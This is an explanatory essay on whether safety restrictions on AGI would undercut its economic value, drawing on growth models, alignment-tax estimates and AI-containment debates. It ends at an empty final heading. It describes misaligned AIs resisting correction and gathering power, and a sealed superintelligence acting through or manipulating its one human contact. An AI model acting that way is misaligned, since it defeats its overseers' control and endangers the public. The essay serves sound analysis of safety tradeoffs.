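# Would the restrictions needed to keep a very powerful AGI safe erode the economic case for building it?

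## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is the stage beyond it, an AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Those who want to build AGI defend the project largely on economic grounds: it would do most paid work, speed up research and raise growth. One objection accepts the power of the technology and draws a different conclusion. An AI strong enough to deliver those gains could also do great harm, so its developers would have to restrict it, perhaps until much of the promised benefit had gone. The objection has five steps:

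1. The economic benefits of AGI come from its capability.
2. The same capability enables great harm, through misuse or through loss of control.
3. The restriction needed to prevent that harm grows with capability.
4. Restriction removes benefit.
5. So the economic case for an AI weakens as its capability rises.

"Restriction" here means any safety limit on who may use an AI, what it answers, what it may do, or how fast its developers build and release it.

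### The premises

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, starts from something close to premises 1 and 2. In it, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect AGI to raise living standards and accelerate science, partly because many copies of one system could work on important problems at the same time. Economists use growth models to quantify premise 1. Premise 1 is weakest where something other than intelligence limits progress. In the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith gives the examples of real-world experiments and new infrastructure. He suggests that if such limits are strong enough, the difference in benefits between superintelligence and fast AI that is only slightly better than people might be less significant. Proposals for "tool AI", which give up autonomy or generality, depend on a similar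 idea.

On premise 2, Shah and colleagues separate two routes to severe harm. In misuse, a user deliberately uses the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Misuse is hard to rule out because many skills are dual-use. For example, the biology that helps to find a drug can also help to make a pathogen more potent. Misalignment at its worst ends in what Carlsmith calls loss of control, in which AIs resist correction and gather power until humans are sidelined or dead. Guarding against these two dangers has different economic costs. A developer can address misuse by refusing particular requests or customers, but a misaligned system is dangerous whoever uses it, so the limits have to apply to the whole system.

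One reason to believe premise 3 is that supervision gets harder as the gap between an AI and its human overseers widens. Some proposals deliberately restrict models more as they become more capable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would leave educational models open to everyone and give researchers the capability their work requires. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, the most capable that exist at a given time, and their use would be recorded. But capability and restriction are less closely linked than premise 3 suggests. Shah and colleagues tie costly safeguards to tests for specific dangerous capabilities, so under their approach a model that only improves at accounting would not need new limits. They also expect more capable AI to be better at monitoring other AI. Restrictions may therefore increase only in steps, or only in a few fields. OpenAI's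 Astra models are the most directly relevant case for premise 3, given their limited features, paused training and shelved release.

Premise 4 is partly common ground. Shah and colleagues write that the security needed to keep thieves from a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) is often costly and can restrict beneficial uses or slow development. Removing a dangerous skill from the model entirely, if that were possible, might damage legitimate uses too much to be practical. They still aim to tell harmful uses from beneficial ones and block only the harmful ones, and they ask for a careful cost-benefit analysis where a safeguard would reduce the benefits. If that worked perfectly, premise 4 would be false for misuse, because the restrictions would not affect honest users. Two Anthropic models are test cases for how close practice comes to this: Claude Mythos, which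 the company offered only to selected organisations, and Claude Fable 5, a public model with some subjects blocked. The extreme case of premise 4 is a superintelligence sealed off from the world, which would be safe but perhaps useless.

### Four kinds of restriction

An *access limit* restricts who may use a model. Approved customers keep nearly all of the model's value, and everyone else gets none directly.

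A *content filter* restricts which requests a model answers. Developers usually enforce it with a second system, a classifier, which estimates how likely an exchange is to be harmful. The model becomes less useful because it can't help with the blocked subjects or with harmless requests that the classifier wrongly flags. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave an early example of overcautious safeguards in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the time of ChatGPT's release. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safety measures that hindered some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures and were more widely adopted, although Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways.

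An *autonomy limit* is a restriction on what an AI may do without human approval. For instance, a developer might train a system to check with its user before any important and irreversible step. These checks require human attention and slow the system down, which matters little when it drafts one contract but a lot when it is valuable because it can finish thousands of jobs overnight.

A *pace limit* is a delay or pause in training or release. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith distinguishes a developer that "burns a lead", using its advantage over rivals to do safety work without falling behind them, from one that drops out of the race and falls behind. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, thinks the case for an idealised, well-coordinated slowdown is quite strong, though he grants that it would postpone real benefits to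 people now alive. For a company, burning a lead may only delay a product, while dropping out may end the business.

### Restriction and alignment

Alignment means making an AI pursue what its developers and users intend, so that it needs fewer outside limits. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasted "capability control" with "motivation selection". The EA Forum's reference entry *Motivation selection method* describes the first as restricting what an AI can do and the second as influencing what it wants to do. Weakening an AI is one form of capability control, but *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group summary of the book, says it may be hard to weaken a system enough to avoid danger and still have something useful. The summary also suggests, more hopefully, that a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared people's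 goals, if people interacted with it in the right way.

Alignment is the most obvious answer to the objection, but it helps more against loss of control than against misuse. People can supervise a trustworthy system less closely and give it more autonomy, but some customers will still want to use it for harm. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but that refusal is itself a restriction on content and, like other such restrictions, risks blocking legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones.

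Carlsmith calls the outcome "victory" if humanity avoids loss of control and also gets access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and "costly non-failure" if it avoids loss of control but forgoes those benefits. In his terms, people solve the alignment problem if they become able to safely draw out the main beneficial abilities of superintelligent agents. They merely handle it if such agents exist but are safe only for a limited set of tasks, such as mathematical research, or in extremely restrictive environments. Anyone who objects that safety restrictions would erode the economic case for AGI is in effect predicting that people will merely handle the problem or end up in costly non-failure. Handling it need not be an economic disaster, because, as Carlsmith notes, other forms of cognitive labour could still supply the benefits that the restricted agents cannot.

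### The safety tax

The safety tax (or alignment tax) is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system compared with an unsafe one. Leike divides it into three parts. With a performance tax, the aligned model does worse at something customers want. A development tax is the money, computing power and staff time that alignment takes. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to align a newly trained model well enough to release it.

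Leike proposes measuring lost performance in computing power. If an aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, it needs twice as much computing power to run, a tax of 100%. He roughly guessed that the development tax for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model built on GPT-3 that learned from human feedback, was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time he wrote, OpenAI could do a comparable job in three.

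The tax can also be negative. Human evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, because an unaligned model is not trained to help and is hard to steer. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, from September 2024, argues more generally that alignment could add capability. Leike's InstructGPT comparison supports this only for alignment. It did not account for content restrictions, which he thought might carry a performance tax of their own.

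Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, distinguished two responses to the tax in a 2020 talk, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*. One is to make developers willing to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by advancing the algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* draws much the same distinction, between a larger "safety budget" and better "safety tech".

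Redwood warns that the idea of a budget works only if the developer chooses the measures that give the most safety for the usefulness they sacrifice. A company under pressure from regulators, its own staff or the public may instead choose whatever satisfies them, and lose a lot of usefulness for little safety. The restrictions on real products, including those of 2026, are therefore weak evidence of how much restriction safety required, whether they were heavy or light.

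### Retained value

A formula helps to keep the quantities apart. It is this report's own, a piece of bookkeeping and not a result from the literature:

N = (1 − r)V − K

N is the retained value, or the economic value left after restrictions and safety costs. V is the value the system would have in free use, r is the share of V lost to restriction, and K is the direct cost of safety, such as security, testing and monitoring. In Leike's terms, lost performance mostly raises r, and development costs go into K. Delay also raises r, because income that arrives later is worth less today. At a discount rate of 5%, delaying a lasting stream of income by one year cuts its present value by a little under 5%, though a firm loses far more if a rival takes its customers during that year.

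With K at zero, a weaker system worth 100 in free use is worth 90 if restrictions remove 10% of its value. A stronger system worth 200 in free use is worth 120 if it loses 40%, so it is still more valuable even though restrictions remove four times as large a share of its value. If it loses 60%, it is worth only 80, less than the weaker system. The break-even loss is 55%, which leaves both systems worth 90. These figures exclude the extra cost of building the stronger system. If that cost is 20, the break-even loss falls to 45%.

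Premises 1 to 4 can thus all be true while step 5 is false. With K at zero, retained value declines only if the usable share, 1 − r, shrinks by a larger factor than V grows. V doubled in the example, so the usable share had to fall by more than half, from 90% to below 45%. If the stronger system had been worth 1,000, restrictions could have removed 91% of its value before it retained only as much as the weaker one. Much of the disagreement about the objection is about V, because someone who expects enormous gains from AGI can accept far more restriction than someone who expects modest gains and still think AGI is worth building.

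### What would follow, and for whom

People in this debate often conflate three conclusions. The mildest is that restrictions reduce an AI's value, which is true whenever r or K is above zero and alignment has not raised V enough to compensate. A bolder claim is that the stronger system is worth less than the weaker one, as in the example at a 60% loss. The boldest is that no version is worth building, which requires N to be below the construction cost for every version a developer could make, including the weak ones. At a 60% loss, the stronger system is still worth 80, so a firm that could build it for 50 and had no weaker model to sell instead would gain 30.

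Loss of control is a better reason than misuse to rank the stronger system below the weaker one. A developer worried about misuse can in principle let the stronger system do most of what the weaker one already did safely, and so keep a value near 90. A developer worried about the system's own aims can't count on keeping that value, because limiting a misaligned superintelligence to easy work does not make it safe.

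Each of these conclusions also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The private case for an AI is its developer's expected profit. The social case is the expected net benefit to society, after also subtracting any expected harm that remains despite the restrictions. Much of that harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Suppose a content filter costs the developer 40 in profit, costs no one else anything, and prevents 70 in expected damage to others. The developer is 40 worse off, but society as a whole is 30 better off. However, Shah and colleagues cite an estimate by Jones and Summers that innovation returns at least $4 to society for every $1 spent, so a pause in useful research may cost the public more than it costs the firm.

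Competition widens the gap. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch to a rival. *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, an economics paper, assumes that safe AGI products are possible and that some funders will back them even at the expense of profit. It concludes that even then the developer they fund cannot minimise the harm, because it has neither the incentive nor the ability to minimise the use of unrestricted products once for-profit firms sell them. One firm's restraint may therefore lower its own retained value and leave much of the danger in place. This difficulty bears on Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause. Economic models of how fast to adopt a dangerous technology start instead from the social case, and they treat step 5 as a question of timing: how much benefit society should give up now to learn whether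 the technology is safe.

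## The economic case for building AGI

How much AGI could be restricted and still be worth building depends largely on V, its value when used freely, and economists disagree enormously about V. In some growth models, output doubles every year once AGI exists. In others, growth stays near its historical rate for decades because a few tasks that machines do badly hold back the rest of the economy. The choice of model also affects the estimated cost of a safety restriction, since forbidding AI to do a task limits output in much the same way as AI being unable to do it.

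### From wages to growth

The advocates' argument starts with wages, which make up more than half of world GDP, as Shah and colleagues note. The incentive to automate work is therefore very large. Software is also cheap to copy, so once one system can do a job, the supply of labour for that job depends on how many chips there are to run it. Some of the copies would do research, and the resulting technology, including better AI, would raise what everyone else can produce. GDP would then grow faster because labour would be more plentiful and technology would improve more quickly.

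In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues also expect AGI to benefit society by raising living standards, speeding up science and making innovation easier for individuals and small organisations. They cite a scenario from Russell (2022) in which everyone on Earth reaches a standard of living considered respectable in a rich country. World GDP would rise tenfold, a gain worth about $13,500 trillion at a 5% discount rate. That is equivalent to about $675 trillion a year forever, starting immediately, so it leaves out the time needed to reach that standard of living. They also cite an estimate that bringing every child up to basic skills would make world GDP 56% higher by 2100. The estimate covers universal basic skills however they are achieved, and AI tutoring might deliver only part of that gain.

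Some of the evidence Shah and colleagues cite comes from existing technology, not AGI. For example, a deep-learning system found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable. Other benefits depend on who can use AGI. Shah and colleagues say that AGI could raise living standards if developers deploy it "safely, widely and cost-effectively", but limiting access to make AGI safer means deploying it less widely. They accept that safety measures may make access conditional, but think access could still be wide enough to matter.

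The economist Tom Cunningham makes a much bolder claim about growth in his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*. He defines AGI as an AI that can do every task a human can, including physical work through robots, whereas the usual definition covers only cognitive work. He then adds AGI to a textbook model as extra workers. If there were 100 million human-equivalent AIs, all in the United States, and their number doubled every year, the effective labour force would roughly double every year too.

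Cunningham says that if labour earns two-thirds of income, GDP would rise by a third each year. His assumptions imply a rise of about 59%, because doubling labour in that model multiplies output by 2^(2/3). Capital would grow as well, so output would soon roughly double each year. Growth in the research workforce might rise from 5% to 100% a year, and in the model he uses, productivity growth would rise by the same factor of 20. Eventually land, energy and minerals would limit the expansion.

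He has a good reply to the objection that firms adopt new technology slowly. If potential output doubles every year, after five years it is 32 times its starting level. Even if actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap to potential output each year, it will have more than doubled by then.

Cunningham's reply on bottlenecks is less helpful here. A bottleneck task limits total output because the rest of production cannot do without it. He argues that if such a task still needs a human, then AGI, as he defines it, hasn't arrived. But a safety restriction can create a bottleneck after AGI has arrived, when a rule or filter stops the AI from doing a task it could do.

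### When computing power replaces labour

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, analyzes the long run more carefully. He assumes that AI can do any valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output can grow indefinitely only if the quantity of bottleneck work also grows or its price rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else expands. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

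AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back an expanding economy. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate all human labour, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. Before AGI, people and computers need each other. Afterwards their contributions simply add up, so the economy can grow by building more computers.

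A worker then earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If Q equals H, workers receive half of all income, and if Q is 99 times H, they receive 1%. As Q grows, labour's share approaches zero, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers.

Restrepo argues that total wages still don't fall below their level before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. That argument weakens if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or other scarce resources. It also applies only to workers as a group, so workers in some occupations can still earn less.

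The model includes no harms, so it covers only V, but it does show which restrictions would be expensive. Restrepo represents a task that AI cannot do as one with an infinite computing cost, and a prohibition that nobody can evade would have the same effect. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to his paper, shows that if AI cannot do one essential physical task, human labour remains necessary even with unlimited computing power. By the same logic, an effective ban on AI in one bottleneck task would end growth driven by computing power alone, while a ban in supplementary work would not change the long-run growth rate.

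The tasks that safety restrictions are most likely to cover look like bottlenecks, which is a problem for the advocates. Restrepo's examples of bottleneck work include science, energy production, infrastructure and national security. His examples of supplementary work include hospitality, design and customer support, and few people worry that AI used in customer support will cause a catastrophe. However, he calls the lists illustrative, and a rule against designing pathogens is far narrower than a rule against biology.

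In Restrepo's model, AI takes over tasks gradually and total wages rise smoothly when computing power is the scarce input. When computing power is plentiful but algorithms are lacking, each advance leads to sudden automation, and wages for the affected skills can drop at once. Restrepo doesn't discuss pace limits, but the model implies that pausing new AI models while data-centre construction continued would push the economy towards a sudden transition.

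### Speeding up research

The most dramatic forecasts depend on AI improving the technology that produces more AI. Restrepo includes scientific work in an extended version of his model. If computing power grows at rate g, output grows at g(1 + 1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β equal to 2 and computing power growing at 20% a year, output would grow at 30% a year. This is extraordinary by historical standards, but growth does not accelerate without limit, because it still depends on how fast computing power expands.

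Runaway growth is possible if AI can improve its own software fast enough on the chips it already has. Shah and colleagues explain this condition using a ratio, r, which compares the returns to extra research effort with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research, better software means more research effort from the same chips. If r is above 1, each improvement then leads to a larger one and growth accelerates without limit, while if r is below 1, growth slows.

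Erdil and colleagues (2024), whom Shah and colleagues cite, estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. For the other fields they examined, including computer vision and linear programming, the median estimate was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. This evidence makes runaway improvement plausible but far from established. The simple model is optimistic in one respect, because it ignores the computing power researchers need for experiments.

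*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of data, and of human labour for the parts of research that AI cannot do, among the things that could slow recursive self-improvement. Outside software, the limits are more familiar, such as the need for physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* summarises a chapter in which Ben Jones finds that these would constrain innovation even if AI intelligence were unlimited. He also concludes that covering a broad range of research tasks matters more than being superintelligent at a few. If he is right, a moderately capable AI with few restrictions could do more for innovation than a superintelligent one that developers confine to a narrow field.

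Automated AI research may also be where developers most need to limit the pace. Shah and colleagues warn that rapid acceleration would leave very little calendar time to notice and react to problems. But a limit would slow the research that is predicted to produce the largest gains.

### What investors are paying for

Investors can back AI companies without accepting any of these growth models, as long as they expect AI products to earn more than they cost and the companies to keep enough of the difference to justify the investment.

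Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are betting heavily on AI. After first-quarter results, they planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its to $195–205 billion. These figures cover all capital spending, so they overstate investment in AI.

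The revenue figures are less reliable. For both OpenAI and Anthropic, they are run rates, which scale recent revenue up to a full year, rather than audited annual revenue. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026) relies on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. The Business Times had put the run rate at just over $40 billion in mid-August. A rise that large in under seven weeks would be remarkable, and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) relies on a single source for its end-of-July figure.

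Taken at face value, the two run rates add up to about $135 billion, less than a fifth of the four companies' planned spending. The comparison is rough, because the four companies also earn money from AI and their data centres will last several years. Still, much of the spending makes sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

These revenues come from models that already have safety restrictions, so they are evidence about retained value, before safety and other costs, but only weak evidence about V. Anthropic reached its run rate while withholding a more capable model from the public. Sales can therefore grow fast even when the best system is heavily restricted, although nobody can observe what the company would have earned without the restrictions.

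### More use than output

Sales show that customers want AI, but not that they produce much more with it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% while software releases rose by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Writing code is only part of making software that people want, and the time programmers spend reviewing AI-written code may also limit these gains.

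McKinsey found a similar gap across companies in *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August. Among firms with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of firms reported any effect on operating profit. Even a small effect counted, and firms judged the effect for themselves.

The delay may be temporary. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, in which measured gains appear late because firms first have to spend heavily on reorganising their work, and statistics miss much of that investment. The steam engine and the computer also took more than a year to transform firms. But an early J-curve and a permanent bottleneck look alike at this stage. If the J-curve explains the gap, output should start to catch up with use over the next few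 years, whereas if bottlenecks explain it, more capable models will keep producing more code but not many more useful programs.

### Weak links

The economist Charles Jones argues that bottlenecks, which he calls weak links, limit the economic gains from AI. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that each of us has access to 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI may well speed up growth eventually, but that the large gains will arrive only when machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that are weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites his argument as a reason to expect little change in overall growth for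 at least the next decade or two.

The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is infinite, tasks are perfect substitutes, and output depends only on their weighted sum. If σ is 1, the economy follows the Cobb-Douglas formula that Cunningham uses. If σ is below 1, tasks are complements. Every task is then essential, and output stays finite even if the quantity of some tasks is infinite.

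Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. These studies mostly find elasticities below 1, which in their model are an upper limit for σ. They also cite evidence from computers. If tasks were good substitutes, the spread of cheap computing should have raised computers' share of income. That share rose to about 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, because computing became so abundant that its price fell faster than its use grew.

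Jones and Tonetti's simulation results depend heavily on what AI can automate. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, US growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy improve like the computer industry, growth eventually explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers may change. Its history of automation also relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research to estimate which tasks machines took over each year, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call heroic.

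They calculated what would have happened if American businesses had used machines only for the tasks machines did in 1950, while the machines themselves improved at their actual rate. The private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, because most of the gain came from using machines for new tasks. A safety regime that let AI become more capable but confined it to a fixed list of permitted tasks would have the same weakness.

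Advocates of rapid growth have answers to the weak-links argument. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement to how seriously people take these constraints. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The model supports the advocates' case only if developers let AI do new tasks as it becomes able to, and safety restrictions would slow that spread.

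### Restricting a tenth of the work

A simple example shows how much depends on σ. Suppose that an economy initially produces 1 unit of output, and that AI multiplies productivity by x in tasks with a combined weight of 0.9. Safety restrictions keep AI out of the remaining tasks, with a weight of 0.1, so their productivity stays at 1. Output is then

Y = [0.9x^ρ + 0.1]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

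When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 1/(0.9/x + 0.1). The Cobb-Douglas case needs its own formula, x^0.9. Without restrictions, output would be x.

| How tasks combine | Output at x = 10 | Output at x = 100 | Restricted weight at which the stronger AI produces no more than the weaker one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 9.1 | 90.1 | 92% |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 7.9 | 63.1 | 55% |
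| σ = 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 18% |
| σ = 0.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 10.4% |
| No restriction | 10 | 100 | – |

If tasks are perfect substitutes, restricting a tenth of the work reduces output by about a tenth, however capable the AI is. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, the same restriction reduces output by 47% with the weaker AI and 91% with the stronger one. The share of output lost, r, can therefore rise steeply with capability even if developers add no new restrictions. This supports the objection better than simply claiming that restrictions must grow with capability.

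Even so, the stronger AI always produces more than the weaker one as long as the restricted tasks stay the same, so step 5 of the objection is then false if it means that total output falls. But the gain can be small. With σ at 0.5, the restricted tenth of tasks keeps output from ever exceeding 10, however capable the AI becomes. Moving from the weaker AI to the stronger one adds 3.9 units of output, compared with 90 without restrictions. If the stronger system costs 5 units more to build and run, the gain doesn't cover the extra cost.

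The last column of the table shows what happens if the stronger AI also needs wider restrictions. With perfect substitutes, developers would have to raise the restricted share of the work from 10% to 92% to eliminate the stronger AI's advantage. With σ at 0.5, raising it to 18% would be enough, and at the value that Jones and Tonetti prefer, 10.4% would be enough. Anyone who accepts their estimate should therefore take the objection seriously, even if they think each new generation of AI will need only slightly more restriction to be safe.

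The example overstates the loss from the restrictions because it assumes that nobody changes jobs. Suppose that people started out spread evenly over all tasks, and AI now does the permitted 90% without them. If they all moved to the restricted 10%, each of those tasks would have ten times as many workers. With σ at 0.5, output would then be the full 10 units with the weaker AI and about 53 with the stronger one. Jones and Tonetti describe the same effect in past automation, where labour concentrated on the tasks that machines hadn't taken over, raising output there. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, likewise find that workers can earn more under partial automation because it raises the value of the remaining bottleneck tasks.

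That solution works only for restrictions that reserve a task for people, such as a rule that a human must approve each decision. It also requires people who can learn the job. Millions of former office workers could probably help check routine decisions, but few could become virologists or check the work of an AI that understands the subject better than they do.

Gans and Goldfarb, by contrast, study production in which the quality of each step multiplies the quality of the others, so one poor step can spoil the result. Automating one task then changes the return to automating neighbouring tasks, and firms may have to adopt several changes together or none at all. By this logic, a filter that blocks one step in drug discovery could make the permitted steps not worth automating either. The share of requests the filter refuses would then understate the economic loss.

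### The reward for evading a restriction

Cunningham accepts that regulation would keep output below its potential. He argues that, with AI this powerful, regulation would have to keep output much further below its potential than usual, and the incentive to skirt the rules or even secede would become "incredibly strong". The example supports his argument. With σ at 0.5, removing the same restriction adds 4.7 units of output when AI is 10 times as productive as people and about 91 units when it is 100 times as productive, so the reward for evasion grows about nineteenfold.

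If people evade the restrictions, less of the economic value is lost, but more of the danger returns. To prevent evasion, governments will need inspectors, secure data centres and probably agreements with other countries, which all add to K, the direct cost of safety. Cunningham does not estimate how often evasion would succeed, and societies sometimes give up large profits from dangerous activities. His argument is strongest where one country or company can gain from breaking a rule while others bear most of the risk.

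Jones adds a reason to expect this conflict early. Weak links slow the benefits of AI, because nearly all of them must be fixed before growth takes off, but they may speed up the harm, because breaking just one can be enough. He gives the example of an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering, which a criminal could use to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Such an AI would need restricting long before it could do most paid work, when the economic gains to offset the cost of the restrictions were still small.

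## A superintelligence sealed off from the world

The most drastic way to restrict a superintelligence, short of not building it, is to cut it off from the world and let out only its answers to questions. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, call containment light if it places little burden on developers, medium if it noticeably compromises the system's performance or slows its development, and heavy if it severely hinders either or makes the AI much less useful. Sealing off a superintelligence could remove nearly all of its value, so the objection that safety restrictions erode the economic case looks strongest here.

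### "Safe, but useless"

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares grant that it is easy to stop an AI from affecting the world. Its owners could bury the computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never let anyone near them. But they call such an AI "safe, but useless", because it can't cure cancer or transform engineering.

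To get any benefit from the AI, people have to open a channel to it, and asking it to invent a new technology opens a very wide one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. If Alice is to build something that no human could have devised, she will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, and the AI can then act in the world through her. The argument requires only that she follow instructions she can't assess. The AI doesn't have to manipulate her, although Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently clever one probably could.

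They conclude that opening the channel gives up the safety that sealing was meant to provide. They think alignment could work in principle, since people might one day build an AI whose goal is good outcomes. But they reject controlling an unaligned AI's output as a way to get good outcomes.

### Whether developers would try

Yudkowsky and Soares also think the debate about sealing is out of date, because AI companies show no sign of wanting to seal their models. Companies train them on computers connected to the internet and let them run code. Microsoft and Apple have been building AI into products that hold people's email, photos and calendars. An assistant that can read email and use the web earns more than one that can't, and a company that kept its AI sealed would lose ground to a more reckless rival.

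The commercial incentive is real, but how companies treat AI they believe they can manage is weak evidence of how they would treat an AI that frightened them. In October 2026, OpenAI did something slightly like sealing when it published hundreds of mathematical results from an internal model without releasing the model. It was still working towards a release, though, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

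If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about developers, none of them will seal their systems, so sealing won't erode the economic value of AI. Developers would still have an economic case for building superintelligence, and the public would bear the danger. A law that made every developer seal its most capable systems would remove the disadvantage of sealing first, but it would also create the kind of large reward for lawbreaking that Cunningham describes.

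### Answers that are easier to check than to find

The dilemma holds only if every channel that lets out something useful also lets out something dangerous. A channel can be useful without being dangerous when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding the two prime factors of a number many hundreds of digits long is beyond today's computers, but anyone who has the factors can confirm them at once by multiplying them, even if they came from a hostile superintelligence.

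Some mathematical proofs work the same way. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down and predict infinite speeds. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had the proof certified in Lean, which "all but guarantees" that it is correct. People still have to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, but that is usually much easier than following the proof.

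OpenAI's release of 6 October is a larger test. It contained 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

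Checking the others is much harder. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised 14 more (Techno-Science, *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without Lean verification. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

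Checking a proof that has no Lean version can therefore take far longer than producing it. Experts typically need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, while a machine may have produced this one in an afternoon. Translating a proof into Lean also takes work. OpenAI's staff helped to write the Lean versions of a separate set of ten results, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. That labour is a direct cost of safety when the check is meant to avoid trusting the AI. But AI could do much of the translation without anyone having to trust it, because Lean checks the translated proof too.

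The Lean proofs show that people can use at least some advanced work from an AI without trusting the AI itself. But the release wasn't a test of containment. There is no sign that OpenAI's model worked in isolation, and its known errors look accidental.

A correct answer can still be dangerous. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has produced results in fields including lattice cryptography. Some newer encryption methods rely on lattices. If an AI proved that one of those methods was weak, Lean could confirm the proof, and criminals could use it. Checking answers protects people from an AI that deceives them, but it does much less to prevent misuse.

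Theorems are also a small part of what people want from superintelligence. Axios suggests that better mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, but someone still has to turn a theorem into a product. Other checkable answers, such as a cheaper delivery schedule or a faster version of an existing program, have a more direct commercial use. But a proof about software can show only that the program meets its specification, and the people who wrote the specification may have forgotten to rule out something harmful.

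### Drugs and machines

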